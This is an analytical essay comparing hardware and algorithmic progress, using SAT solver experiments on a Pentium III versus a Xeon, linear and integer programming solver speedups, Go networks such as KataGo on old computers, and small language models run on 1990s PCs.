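Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies all three. With three variables, a person can check all eight combinations by hand. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, and engineers who use SAT solvers to verify circuits and programs produce formulas with tens of thousands of variables. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, so developers compete to make solvers that do well on the formulas people need to solve.

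In the early 1990s, most solvers that could prove either that a formula can be satisfied or that it can't used backtracking. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If it guesses that A is true in the example, the second clause forces C to be true, and the third then forces B to be false. When a guess makes a clause impossible to satisfy, the solver undoes its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

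Plain backtracking keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not X or not Y or Z" and "not X or not Y or not Z". X and Y can't both be true, because Z would then have to be both true and false. A backtracking solver that sets X to true, then assigns ten unrelated variables, and then sets Y to true may hit this contradiction once for every combination of the ten, or up to 1,024 times. A clause-learning solver traces the first failure back to X and Y, adds the clause "not X or not Y", and avoids the combination from then on. Learned clauses take up a lot of memory, so modern solvers regularly delete the ones that seem least useful.

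The solver GRASP introduced clause learning in the mid-1990s, and Chaff made it fast in 2001 with data structures designed for the computers it would run on. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports that clause learning was up to 100 times faster than any other approach on problems from bounded model checking, a way of verifying circuits and programs.

### The experiment

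The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III and 1.5 GB of memory, and the new one had 2.6 GHz Xeon processors and 128 GB. On both machines, each solver could use 900 seconds and 512 MB per problem. Fichte and colleagues wanted to use an older PC, but modern operating systems and solvers need a machine with about 1 GB of memory, and a Pentium II can properly use only half that. They ran a 2019 version of Linux on the Pentium III and used current compilers, so the new solvers' results include any effect of that newer software. They left out solvers that use several processor cores at once.

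| Problems solved, out of 200 | Year | 1999 Pentium III | 2019 Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| *Total for the old solvers (out of 600)* | | 124 | 272 |
| *At least one old solver succeeded* | | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| *Total for the new solvers (out of 600)* | | 277 | 559 |
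| *At least one new solver succeeded* | | 124 | 198 |

Glucose on the Pentium III and Forklift on the Xeon each solved 105 problems. The new solvers on the old machine averaged 92, and the old solvers on the new machine averaged 91. But someone who could try all three of a team's solvers on every problem would solve more with the old solvers on the new machine, by 134 to 124. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the experiment as suggesting that better algorithms mattered just as much as better hardware, which fits the totals. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, which shares three authors with the experiment, says that algorithmic progress "dominates", but the table doesn't support that.

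Going from 43 solved problems to 105 might take a machine 3 times faster or 300 times faster, depending on how hard the extra problems are, so the counts alone don't give a speed ratio. But because the two mixed totals are nearly equal, one can estimate a ratio from the speeds of the machines. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) timed unchanged optimization software on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a recent desktop PC, and found the PC about 20 times faster. The ratio of clock speeds was about 5.4 for those two machines and 5.6 for the two in the SAT experiment, so the Xeon in the SAT experiment was probably also about 20 times faster than the Pentium III used there.

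The new solvers therefore made up for a machine about 20 times slower, a compute-equivalent gain of about 20 over the 13 to 16 years between the two teams. At that rate, software efficiency doubled every three to four years, close to the three and a half years that Christiano's factor of 50 implies for chess. The estimate is rough because SAT solvers depend heavily on memory speed and may not have sped up by the same factor on newer hardware as Koch's software did.

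### Did software and hardware reinforce each other?

With all four totals, one can check whether the two kinds of progress simply add up. New software alone raised the total from 124 to 277, a gain of 153. New hardware alone raised it to 272, a gain of 148. If each gain were the same with or without the other, the new solvers on the new machine would score

124 + 153 + 148 = 425.

They scored 559, so 134 successes appeared only when the new software ran on the new hardware. Software accounted for 35% of the total progress of 435 when measured on the old machine and 66% when measured on the new one. The invented chess ratings earlier showed a similar difference.

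These figures don't prove that new solvers make better use of a fast machine. Suppose the new software made every problem 20 times faster to solve, and the new hardware did the same. With either improvement alone, the 900-second limit would be enough for any problem that an old solver could finish on the Pentium III in 20 × 900 seconds, or 5 hours. With both, it would be enough for any problem that took up to 400 × 900 seconds, or 100 hours. If many of the 200 problems took between 5 and 100 hours, the last total would be much higher than 425, even though neither improvement affected the other.

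The set of problems could well have this property. The people who compiled it had graded problems from two earlier competitions by difficulty and sampled them according to a bell curve. If difficulty for these six solvers also followed a bell curve, on a logarithmic scale of time, the expected number of successes from the two separate gains would be about 436 instead of 425, which accounts for very little of the excess. But Fichte and colleagues chose this set after a trial in which Glucose solved 189 of the 200 problems on a modern machine. They had rejected one collection as too easy, another as mostly easy, and the recent competition problems partly because many were too large for the old computer. Choosing problems that a new solver on new hardware can nearly always solve guarantees a high total for that combination.

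The ceiling has the opposite effect. The new solvers on the new machine failed only 41 times out of 600, so even a much stronger combination could have scored only slightly higher. The ceiling is a bigger obstacle when counting the problems that at least one solver in a team could solve. Adding the gains on that measure predicts 53 + 71 + 81 = 205 out of 200, so it can't show reinforcement at all.

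Better evidence comes from three solvers that Donald Knuth wrote for his textbook, all in the same style and without tricks for particular hardware. His plain backtracking solver, which uses the oldest method, solved 6 problems on both the Pentium III and the Xeon, which is 20 years newer. A backtracking solver that looks ahead before each guess went from 16 on the Pentium III to 19 on the Xeon, and his clause-learning solver, which uses the newest method, went from 30 to 98. In bad cases the work of plain backtracking doubles with each additional variable, so a machine 20 times faster can handle only four or five more variables in the same time. Faster hardware helped much on these problems only after someone had found a method whose work grows more slowly.

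### Which old solvers, and which answers?

The near tie also depends on the age of the "old" software. All three old solvers were four years newer than the old computer and already used clause learning. Fichte and colleagues also ran two earlier solvers, satz from 1998 and SATO from 2000, which solved 7 and 17 problems on the Pentium III and 9 and 19 on the Xeon. Two decades of hardware progress thus let each solve only two more problems, whereas switching to Glucose on the old machine would have added about 90. The near tie therefore describes progress after the breakthrough around 2001.

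The experiment has also changed since Fichte and colleagues first presented it in 2020. Their old team was then siege, GRASP and zChaff (a version of Chaff), and the four totals were 158, 281, 240 and 573. Adding the gains predicted 363, which left an excess of 210. The count of problems solved by at least one solver tied at 124. But nobody had checked the answers, and *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the 2020 experiment "bogus" for this reason. In one example, zChaff declared a problem satisfiable within a tenth of a second, without making any guesses. GRASP gave the same wrong answer, while the other solvers correctly found that no solution exists.

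Biere and colleagues expected that correcting the errors would make the new software look much better. In the extended version, dated February 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers and replaced two of the old solvers with Forklift and Jerusat. They dropped GRASP because of a bug in how it reads its input, and zChaff because it gave nine wrong results. The old team's total on the Xeon rose from 240 to 272 because Forklift is stronger than either dropped solver. The excess over the sum of the gains shrank from 210 to 134. Biere and colleagues also objected that the set of problems was small and unusual, and the extended version uses the same set. With three solvers per team, one substitution can change the winner, so I read the result only as a rough tie.

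### The champion that did badly on the old machine

MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, that year's solver competition. It solved 187 problems on the Xeon, one fewer than Glucose, but only 72 on the Pentium III, 33 fewer than Glucose and 28 fewer than CaDiCaL. MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved more problems than MapleSat19 on the Pentium III (83) but fewer on the Xeon (173).

Fichte and colleagues first suspected that MapleSat19 ran out of memory, because it keeps a record of learned clauses even after deleting them, but they saw no sign of this. They now suspect that its developers had tuned it strongly to modern hardware, with data structures suited to large caches (the small, fast memory inside a processor) and matching rules for when to learn and when to restart. If they are right, this is an example of adaptation. The 2019 version of another solver, Lingeling, also did worse than its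 2013 version on the Pentium III, by 67 to 85. The gap was smaller on the Xeon, at 178 to 186.

The age of the problems does not explain the difficulty, since the 2019 winner came first when Biere and colleagues ran 24 solvers on the 2002 competition's problems, using a machine from 2016. But the short time limit may explain as much as the small caches do. If the Xeon is 20 times faster, 900 seconds on the Pentium III correspond to 45 seconds on the Xeon, while recent competitions allow 5,000. Developers who tune a solver for long runs may give up some speed in short ones. For instance, a 2016 predecessor of MapleSat19 switched to a different way of choosing its guesses after 2,500 seconds. Running MapleSat19 on the Xeon with a 45-second limit would help to separate the two explanations, because it would shorten the time but keep the large caches.

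### Thirty years of solvers on one machine

Biere and colleagues collected their 24 solvers, mostly competition winners from 1992 to 2022, to answer a claim by two well-known researchers that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. They repaired the old code so it compiled and gave correct answers, then gave each solver 5,000 seconds per problem on 2,000 problems from six competitions. With minor exceptions, newer solvers solved more problems on all six sets. Most yearly gains were small, but a bigger one came every three to five years. One came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify a formula before searching it, and another came in 2016 or 2019, depending on the set.

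The direction of the result is convincing because it holds for problems from both 2002 and 2022. Biere and colleagues give two reasons for caution. They all organize the competition or take part in it, so they have an interest in showing that it works. Developers also tune their solvers on problems from past competitions, which gives newer solvers an advantage on those sets. The gains may also be smaller in other uses. Biere and colleagues mention a study of solvers that a larger optimization program calls repeatedly. In that study, the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 beat MiniSat on only two families of problems.

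Every solver in the museum ran on the same 2016 computer, so the museum compares old and new solvers only on modern hardware. The Pentium III experiment is the only one that measures what the old hardware could have done with newer solvers.

### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest cost of a delivery plan, when that quantity and the limits on the plan are weighted sums of the plan's variables. Integer programming is harder because some variables must be whole numbers. A solver usually handles this by splitting the problem into a tree of linear programs. There is a long record of software for both, which companies have sold since the 1960s or earlier.

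Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, measured how much faster linear programming became between 1988 and 2004. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), he reports that algorithms became about 3,300 times faster and machines about 1,600 times faster, for a combined factor of 5.28 million. On a logarithmic scale, software contributed 52% of the combined speedup. In the mid-1980s, specialists generally believed that linear programming software was mature and would improve little further, so they didn't know they had a large software overhang.

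For integer programming, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 problems using identical machines. He compared each version with the next and multiplied the average speedups, which gave a total factor of more than 29,000. Version 6.5, released in 1998, contributed a factor of more than 10. Researchers had by then published some thirty years of relevant theory, but commercial products used almost none of it, so CPLEX's developers set out to add as much as they could. This example of software overhang is unusually well documented because the ideas were already in print and only the programming was missing. However, Bixby ran the tests on computers from 2007, and the speedup on a 1998 machine might have been larger or smaller.

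The factor of 29,000 needs care. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these versions directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speedup of only 68. In a direct comparison, the time limit hides most of the gain. The 1991 version solved only 15% of a similar set of problems within Bixby's limit of 30,000 seconds, and counting each failure as 30,000 seconds may greatly understate the time it needed. Multiplying the speedups between successive versions avoids much of this problem, but each speedup is measured on a different set of problems, those that at least one of the two versions could solve. There may therefore be no single problem that became 29,000 times faster to solve. The speedup for a typical problem probably lies between 68 and 29,000, though "typical" may not mean much when the first version couldn't solve most of the problems.

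*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* uses a 21-year record of CPLEX and Gurobi, and warns that the head of Gurobi designed the benchmark and had a reason to show large improvements. It still considers the estimate conservative, because the time limit made the early versions look better than they were.

Koch and colleagues, some of whom also work for a solver company, extended the measurements to 2020. For each problem, they took the fastest of several solvers from around 2001 and the fastest from around 2020, and ran both on a modern desktop PC. Averaged over the problems that both could solve within a day, the new software was about 9 times faster in linear programming and 50 times faster in integer programming. Hardware also became about 20 times faster, so the total speedup was roughly 180-fold for linear programming and 1,000-fold for integer programming. On a logarithmic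 scale, software contributed 42% and 57% of these speedups, respectively. The speedup varied widely between problems. One integer problem took 32 hours with old software on an old Pentium III and under 3 seconds with new software on the new PC. Another ran only 57 times faster, and the faster hardware can explain most of that.

These averages leave out the largest change. Of 240 problems in a standard collection from 2017, the old integer solvers couldn't solve 149 in a day, even on the modern PC. The new ones took an average of 104 seconds on them. Any single number for progress in solvers depends on how such failures are counted. Koch and colleagues refuse to turn this into a speed ratio, but they show what different choices would give. If each failure counts as the time limit, the average speedup is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of a day. If each failure counts as a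 hundred times the one-day limit, it is 8,125.

More computing power would have done little for the old integer solvers. Running them for a day instead of two hours solved only 14 more problems. The SAT solvers from 2003 gained far more from hardware, which more than doubled the number of problems they solved.

Koch and colleagues also found that software and hardware progress can work against each other. New integer methods are mainly designed to shrink the tree of linear programs. Of 339 problems, the old solvers finished 2 without branching and the new ones finished 25. But recent processors have improved mostly by adding cores, which work on many branches at once and so help less when the tree is smaller. In earlier decades, software and hardware progress complemented each other more. The SAT experiment couldn't have detected this effect because every solver ran on a single core.

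Nobody has tested the 2020 solvers on a 2001 computer. They need 64-bit processors and newer instructions, so they won't run on a Pentium III. The speedups of 9 and 50 times from new software apply to a modern machine, and the gain on a 2001 computer could be considerably smaller. Graphics processors may shift the balance between hardware and software again. No leading solver used them in 2020, but *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* now includes them among the newer techniques.

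### Grace's six domains

The best-known estimate of how much hardware and algorithms each contribute to progress predates most of these experiments. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered existing records on SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes integer programming) and machine learning. She concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gains.

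The evidence behind that range is uneven. Grace's data on chess and Go were consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress, but the chess estimates were very noisy. The estimate for physics simulations was also about half, but it came from a selection of examples in which software had helped. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year while computing power increased ten-thousand-fold over two decades, and Grace couldn't tell how much of the growth came from hardware. Some integer programming solvers had doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware, which is faster than her overall range suggests.

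Grace compared SAT competition results from 2007, 2009 and 2011 and found that performance improved by 5 to 15% a year. Over 16 years that compounds to a factor of between 2 and 9, well below the factor of 20 that the Pentium III experiment implies. She noticed the same discrepancy in her own data, where surveys showed much faster progress than competitions did when researchers chose the survey problems after the fact. She put more trust in comparisons planned before the results were known, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the higher SAT figure. People also tend to study a problem because it has improved a lot, so she recommended treating many of her estimates as optimistic.

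Grace also found that most improvements were incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over several years. CPLEX's tenfold improvement in 1998 and clause learning are exceptions, although the benefits of clause learning took several years and at least two solvers to arrive. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her range of 50 to 100% "with low confidence". Thompson and Sherry examined 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2022) because they thought many claims about algorithmic progress rested on inadequate data or a few narrow problems. SAT and integer programming are two such problems, and both attracted decades of competition and commercial investment that most algorithms never get.

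## What changes when the program is a trained network, as in Go?

People wrote Stockfish 8 and the SAT solvers by hand, so a programmer in 1995 could have typed them in from a copy. A modern Go program gets most of its strength from a neural network, a long calculation that contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer finds the weights by playing millions of games against itself and repeatedly adjusting the network to predict the better moves and the eventual winner. A PC from 2001 could probably use weights from 2022 to play like a weak professional, far better than any Go program of its time. But producing those weights on the same PC would have taken hundreds of thousands of years.

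### Why the older programs stayed weak

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Some Go servers also award 8 and 9 dan. Professionals have a separate scale.

A chess engine can roughly judge who is winning by counting pieces. According to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), nobody had found a comparable rule for Go. Deep search could not replace one because looking two moves ahead for each side from an empty board means about 17 billion lines, compared with about 1.5 million in chess. GNU Go, which relied on hand-written rules of thumb, played at around 10 kyu. According to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), programs were generally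 still below 6 kyu in 2006.

That year researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no rule for judging positions. The program plays many games to the end from a given position, using quick, partly random moves, and treats the position as good if it wins most of them. It spends more time on the moves that have done best so far. Programs reached 2 or 3 dan within a few years and then stalled. *Learning to Play* puts the ceiling at 4 to 5 dan, and *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* puts it at roughly 6 dan in 2015. Some researchers suspected that the full-sized board was too big for the method.

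### How a network guides the search

DeepMind's AlphaGo got past that ceiling by adding trained networks to the tree search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a free program that works in a similar way but learns entirely from games against itself. Its network estimates, for a given position, how likely each move is to be good and who will win. The estimate of who will win replaces the random games.

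The search grows a tree one position at a time. Each step, called a playout, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates once. At every branch the program follows the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N).

V is the average evaluation of the positions examined after that move, and P is the probability the network gave the move beforehand. N is the number of playouts so far for that move, and T is the total for all moves at that branch.

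Suppose T is 100. Move A has V = 0.50, P = 0.40 and 70 playouts, and move B has V = 0.45, P = 0.20 and 9 playouts. A scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and B scores 0.45 + 0.22 = 0.67, so the next playout goes to B. If B's average stays at 0.45, its score falls below A's after about eleven more playouts, and the search returns to A. Moves with a tiny P hardly ever get a playout, so the program can ignore most of the board.

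The hobbyist xela (2018), in *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines*, measured how much a network adds to the Go program Leela on an ordinary processor. Running on one thread of a desktop PC with five minutes per player, Leela rated 2526 with its network and 1856 without, on a scale that puts GNU Go at 1500. With one minute per player, the ratings were 2099 and 1390. The errors are more than 100 points either way, but cutting the thinking time to a fifth did not visibly reduce the network's advantage.

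### Is one position per move enough for 5 dan?

A reader commenting on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* claimed that KataGo, running on a single CPU core with one playout per move, held a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server. The reader added that old engines couldn't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. With one playout, the program does no search and plays the move its network rates highest, so using a single core affects how long a move takes but not how good it is.

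KataGo's published ratings allow 1,200 positions per move, so they don't show how strong the network is with almost no search, but several other tests do. In the forum thread *KataGo V1.3*, Vargo tested a 2020 network at one playout per move against the commercial program Zen. KataGo won 19–1 against a 4-dan setting and lost 2–8 to an 8-dan setting. According to a post in *What is the strength of KataGo?*, a more recent network held an 8-dan rank on the KGS server with one position per move.

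*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a still later network, KataGo, plays at the level of a weak professional without search. One piece of evidence is that three bots running KataGo this way ranked between 31st and 35th on the KGS server, among some of Europe's best players. The other is a chain of ratings that starts with ELF OpenGo, which beat top professionals 20–0 while searching 80,000 positions per move and is assumed to rate at least 4395. Cutting ELF's search to 1,600 positions lowers its rating by about 834 points, and KataGo without search is another 823 points weaker, which puts KataGo at 2738. The top human was rated 3845 at the time. Because the chain depends on the assumed rating for ELF and on a long extrapolation, its agreement with the KGS ranks matters more than the exact figure.

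The reader's figure of 5 dan was therefore reasonable for a network of 2020 but too low for later ones. The remark about old engines is less certain. It holds for the programs of 2006, but the best Monte Carlo programs of 2015 had reached about the same rank, and a dan on one server may not equal a dan on another. These ratings also assume ordinary opponents. In the same 2022 paper, a trained adversary beat KataGo in over 90% of games by exploiting a blind spot, even when KataGo searched thousands of positions.

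### An estimate for old computers

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of Go programs on old hardware, but the size of the networks allows an estimate. Take a small KataGo network with 10 blocks and 128 channels, meaning that it keeps 128 numbers for every point on the board. Each block has two layers. In each layer, every one of the 128 new numbers at a point is a weighted sum of the 128 old numbers at that point and its eight neighbors. The number of weights is

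10 × 2 × 9 × 128 × 128 ≈ 2.95 million.

The program uses every weight once at each of the 361 points, with one multiplication and one addition, which makes

2.95 million × 361 × 2 ≈ 2.13 billion FLOP.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports a measured figure of 2.11 billion. The same count for the six-block network gives one million weights, or 4 MB at four bytes each.

*Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 2001) lists a PC with a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 that ran at 483 million FLOP per second on small systems of equations with one compiler, and at 955 million on larger ones with optimized code. Evaluating a network is mostly the same kind of arithmetic and needs less precision than Dongarra's 64-bit tests, so the PC could probably reach the higher speed. A 75 MHz Pentium that did as much per clock cycle would run at 24 to 48 million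 FLOP per second, which is likely optimistic for a 1995 chip. Dividing the FLOP per evaluation by these speeds gives the following times.

| KataGo network | Billion FLOP per evaluation | Memory for weights | Pentium 4, 1.5 GHz (2001) | Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 0.70 | 4 MB | 0.7–1.4 s | 15–29 s |
| 10 blocks | 2.11 | 12 MB | 2.2–4.4 s | 44–87 s |
| 15 blocks | 7.07 | 40 MB | 7–15 s | 2.5–5 min |
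| 20 blocks | 16.8 | 94 MB | 18–35 s | 6–12 min |
| 40 blocks | 33.4 | 189 MB | 35–69 s | 12–23 min |

The network that plays like a weak professional without search has 40 blocks. At 35 seconds per evaluation, the Pentium 4 could play the 120 moves of a typical game in 70 minutes. The weights would fit in the memory of the 1999 PC from the SAT experiment, though many home computers of the time had less.

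On the owner's machine, the large network should still beat a smaller one that searches more. The 10-block network is 16 times faster, which is four doublings of speed. KataGo's training site estimates that each doubling is worth 150 to 250 points, so the smaller network would gain 600 to 1,000. But at equal search, the best 40-block network from June 2020 is about 1,600 points stronger than a well-trained 10-block one. KataGo's documentation also recommends the large network to users with weak hardware. Vargo's matches are less favorable to it. In those, a program with 200 playouts won 91 games in 100 against a copy of itself with 100 playouts. That is a gain of about 400 points for one doubling, and four such doublings would close the gap. But games between two copies of one program tend to exaggerate gains.

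On the 1995 Pentium, only the two smallest networks would fit comfortably in 16 MB of memory, and the smallest could evaluate 6 to 12 positions in a three-minute move. Wu rated an early six-block network as a strong or top amateur at 1,600 positions per move. Nobody seems to have measured how well it plays at about ten, and extrapolating across the roughly seven doublings between ten and 1,600 would be guesswork.

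Dongarra lists a 32-processor NEC SX-4, a supercomputer designed in the mid-1990s, at 31 billion FLOP per second, enough to evaluate the 40-block network in 1.1 seconds. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, that network becomes superhuman beyond 128 playouts per move. The NEC would need about two minutes and twenty seconds for 128 playouts. So around the time Deep Blue beat Kasparov, an existing supercomputer could probably have beaten the best Go players if it had been given the network's 47 million trained parameters.

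### The weights carry the computation that produced them

KataGo learned those 47 million numbers from about 57 million games against itself. When the Pentium 4 evaluates a position, it benefits from that computation without having to repeat it. A strong result on an old machine therefore shows only that the machine could have run such a program. Whether anyone could have made the program at the time depends on the compute needed to develop it.

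Wu's figures allow a rough estimate of how long older machines would have taken to train KataGo. His shorter training runs reached about professional strength, with search, after two days. By then the program had made the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations of the 20-block network. At 16.8 billion FLOP each, that is 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, not counting the work of adjusting the weights. The Pentium 4 would have needed about 1,400 years for this computation, and the NEC about 43.

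*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that training the 2022 network took at least 15,900 days of computing on a V100, a data-center graphics processor, compared with about 40 for Wu's two-day run. That is about 400 times as much, so the same training would take more than half a million years on the Pentium 4 and about 17,000 years on the NEC.

A professional-level program may still have been possible in the 1990s. Twenty of the NEC machines could have matched Wu's two-day run in about two years, if their owners had known his methods and used the machines for nothing else. But a test on an old PC can't show how long training would have taken, because the PC runs the finished weights at the same speed however long they took to produce.

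### More training, less search

Training compute and running compute can partly replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He tested networks on the 9×9 board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player of the same strength needed about 15 times less running compute, until the search was down to a single position.

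The result surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement in play to take much less compute at run time than in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. The extra training is done only once, though, and it reduces the compute needed for every move.

In a similar case from KataGo's records, the 10-block network was rated −280 when the project first moved on to larger networks. More training, partly on games that those larger networks had played, raised its rating to 300 without changing its size or the computation each evaluation needs. If each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 points, a computer would have to be 5 to 15 times faster to produce the same 580-point gain.

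This makes latent capability harder to pin down for networks than for hand-written programs. Someone who wants a 2001 PC to play better Go can use more compute to train the network today, so the PC's latent capability depends partly on how much training compute is used. A fall in the running compute needed for a given level of play may also reflect heavier training as much as better methods. It is uncertain how well the exchange rate from Hex carries over to other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work on Connect Four and Pentago, where strength also rose predictably with training compute, but the factor of 15 comes from Hex on a small board.

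Better methods have also reduced the compute needed for training. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero, used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu passed its strength in 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less. When he removed his improvements one at a time, the slowdowns multiplied to only about 9 times. One improvement was to search deeply on only a quarter of the moves, so that the program finished more games. Another was to train the network to predict who would own each point of the board, which gave it feedback on specific parts of the board as well as the result. Wu suspected that 9 was too low because some of the techniques were still becoming more useful when his test runs ended. He attributed part of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

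Training efficiency kept improving, but by smaller amounts. KataGo's next run, which ended in June 2020, was 1.5 to 2 times more efficient and passed the 19-day result in 12 to 14 days. Volunteers have since contributed more than 106 million training games. In July 2026 the project released its first networks built on the transformer, the design behind language models. KataGo's developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The estimate for the 2001 PC uses a 2022 network, so it is probably out of date.

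### Networks in chess

Networks have given old computers less strength for the compute they use in chess than in Go, because hand-written chess formulas were already good. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions. Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. hippke's later measurements agree with this. In them, Stockfish 8 reached 3000 at about 8,200 positions per second, which is roughly what a 100 MHz Pentium should manage.

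Leela would still have been stronger than Kasparov on a PC from the time of his match. But its disadvantage grew on slower hardware, and hippke warned that some old machines couldn't run the larger networks. In the 2021 discussion, hippke suggested that this might be true of networks in general because they need a certain amount of memory. In the Go estimate, memory is also a limit, but slower hardware doesn't put the network at a disadvantage, because the alternative to a network in Go was so poor.

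Stockfish has used a network to score positions since version 12, in 2020. One person replying to Christiano recommended version 11 for the experiment, saying the network needed more memory than a 1997 machine had. They gave no figures, and PCs of the period varied widely. Someone else asked how much strength the new versions lose on processors without instructions that handle several numbers at once, but nobody in the discussion answered.

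Christiano also wanted a version of Stockfish from before it used a neural network, but mainly because of the compute used in development. Much of a network's quality comes from the computers that played its training games, so crediting that quality to the programmers would overstate what human research achieves.

The reader who brought up KataGo objected that this leaves out most of what matters, arguing that Go programs improved because new hardware made networks practical, while the algorithms came from fairly old literature. Christiano answered that machine learning also advances by small tricks, and Wu's result supports him. Wu cut the computation fiftyfold on the same model of graphics processor, which is progress in software, and much of it came from small, separate improvements like those chess programmers had been making for decades.

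## How well can old computers run modern language models?

A home PC from the late 1990s can run a modern language model if the model is tiny. In December 2024 EXO Labs, which makes software for running AI on ordinary computers, used a Pentium II to generate children's stories faster than most people can read them. A model large enough to answer general questions would take about eight hours to write a 200-word answer on the same machine. Such demonstrations measure speed but rarely the quality of the output. Graphics cards a few years old provide better evidence of software overhang, because the models that fit on them have improved greatly.

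### What one token costs

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word and averages about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the program uses nearly every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights, usually called parameters, needs about 2N operations per token. This estimate leaves out the work of relating the new token to earlier ones, which is small when the text is short.

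The processor also has to fetch every weight from memory for every token. That matters less in Go, where KataGo uses each weight 361 times per position. A language model uses each weight only once per token, so two limits apply:

- tokens per second ≤ operations per second / 2N
- tokens per second ≤ bytes read per second / (N × bytes per weight)

A model with a billion one-byte parameters performs 2 billion operations and reads 1 GB of weights from memory for each token. On modern hardware, the memory reads usually limit the speed. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* explains that the processor finishes its arithmetic so quickly that it sits idle until the next weights arrive.

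### A Pentium II running Windows 98

EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* used a PC with 128 MB of memory, which the company bought on eBay for £118.88. The PC's processor ran at 350 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. The software was based on llama2.c, a 700-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. EXO adapted the program and compiled it with a 26-year-old compiler.

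| Parameters | Tokens per second | Operations per token | Implied operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 | 0.52 million | 20 million |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 30 million | 31 million |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (extrapolated) | 2 billion | 19 million |

The last figure becomes 23 million if we count all 1.24 billion parameters of Llama 3.2 1B. All three rows therefore imply roughly 20 to 31 million operations per second, although the largest model is several thousand times the size of the smallest. The number of tokens the machine generates per second falls roughly in proportion to the size of the model.

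At 0.0093 tokens per second, each token takes 108 seconds. A 200-word answer is about 267 tokens, so it would take eight hours. The program also processes the question one token at a time, which would add two hours for a 50-word question.

Even that may be optimistic. The billion-parameter model doesn't fit in 128 MB, so EXO timed a piece that did and combined the result with a test of the disk's read speed. At the speeds of the two smaller models, the arithmetic alone would take 80 to 120 seconds per token, so the estimate leaves little or no time for reading from the disk. If the weights take four bytes each, as in Karpathy's original program, the PC would have to read about 5 GB for every token. Disk connections on PCs of that age usually carried at most 33 MB per second, so this would take at least two and a half minutes. Storing each weight in one byte would cut the time to about 40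 seconds.

A better program could probably run the models that fit in memory faster. The 15-million-parameter model needed only about 62 MB of weights per second, far less than the PC's memory could supply, so arithmetic limited its speed. EXO's program completed one operation every 11 to 17 clock cycles, while the slower of the two Pentium 4 speeds in the Go estimate is about one every three cycles. A Pentium II that matched this rate would run roughly four to six times faster than in EXO's test.

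### From a Commodore 64 to a 2016 server

Yeo (2025), a programmer who restores old computers, ported Karpathy's program to DOS and timed it on eight PCs. The same operations-per-second check works for these machines. The table includes EXO's PC for comparison.

| Machine | Tokens per second, 260,000 parameters | Tokens per second, 15 million parameters | Implied million operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
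| 486, 66 MHz (1990s) | 2.08 | too large | 1.1 |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 15.32 | 0.43 | 8–13 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz (EXO) | 39.31 | 1.03 | 20–31 |
| Pentium III, 667 MHz (2001) | 80.04 | 2.35 | 42–71 |
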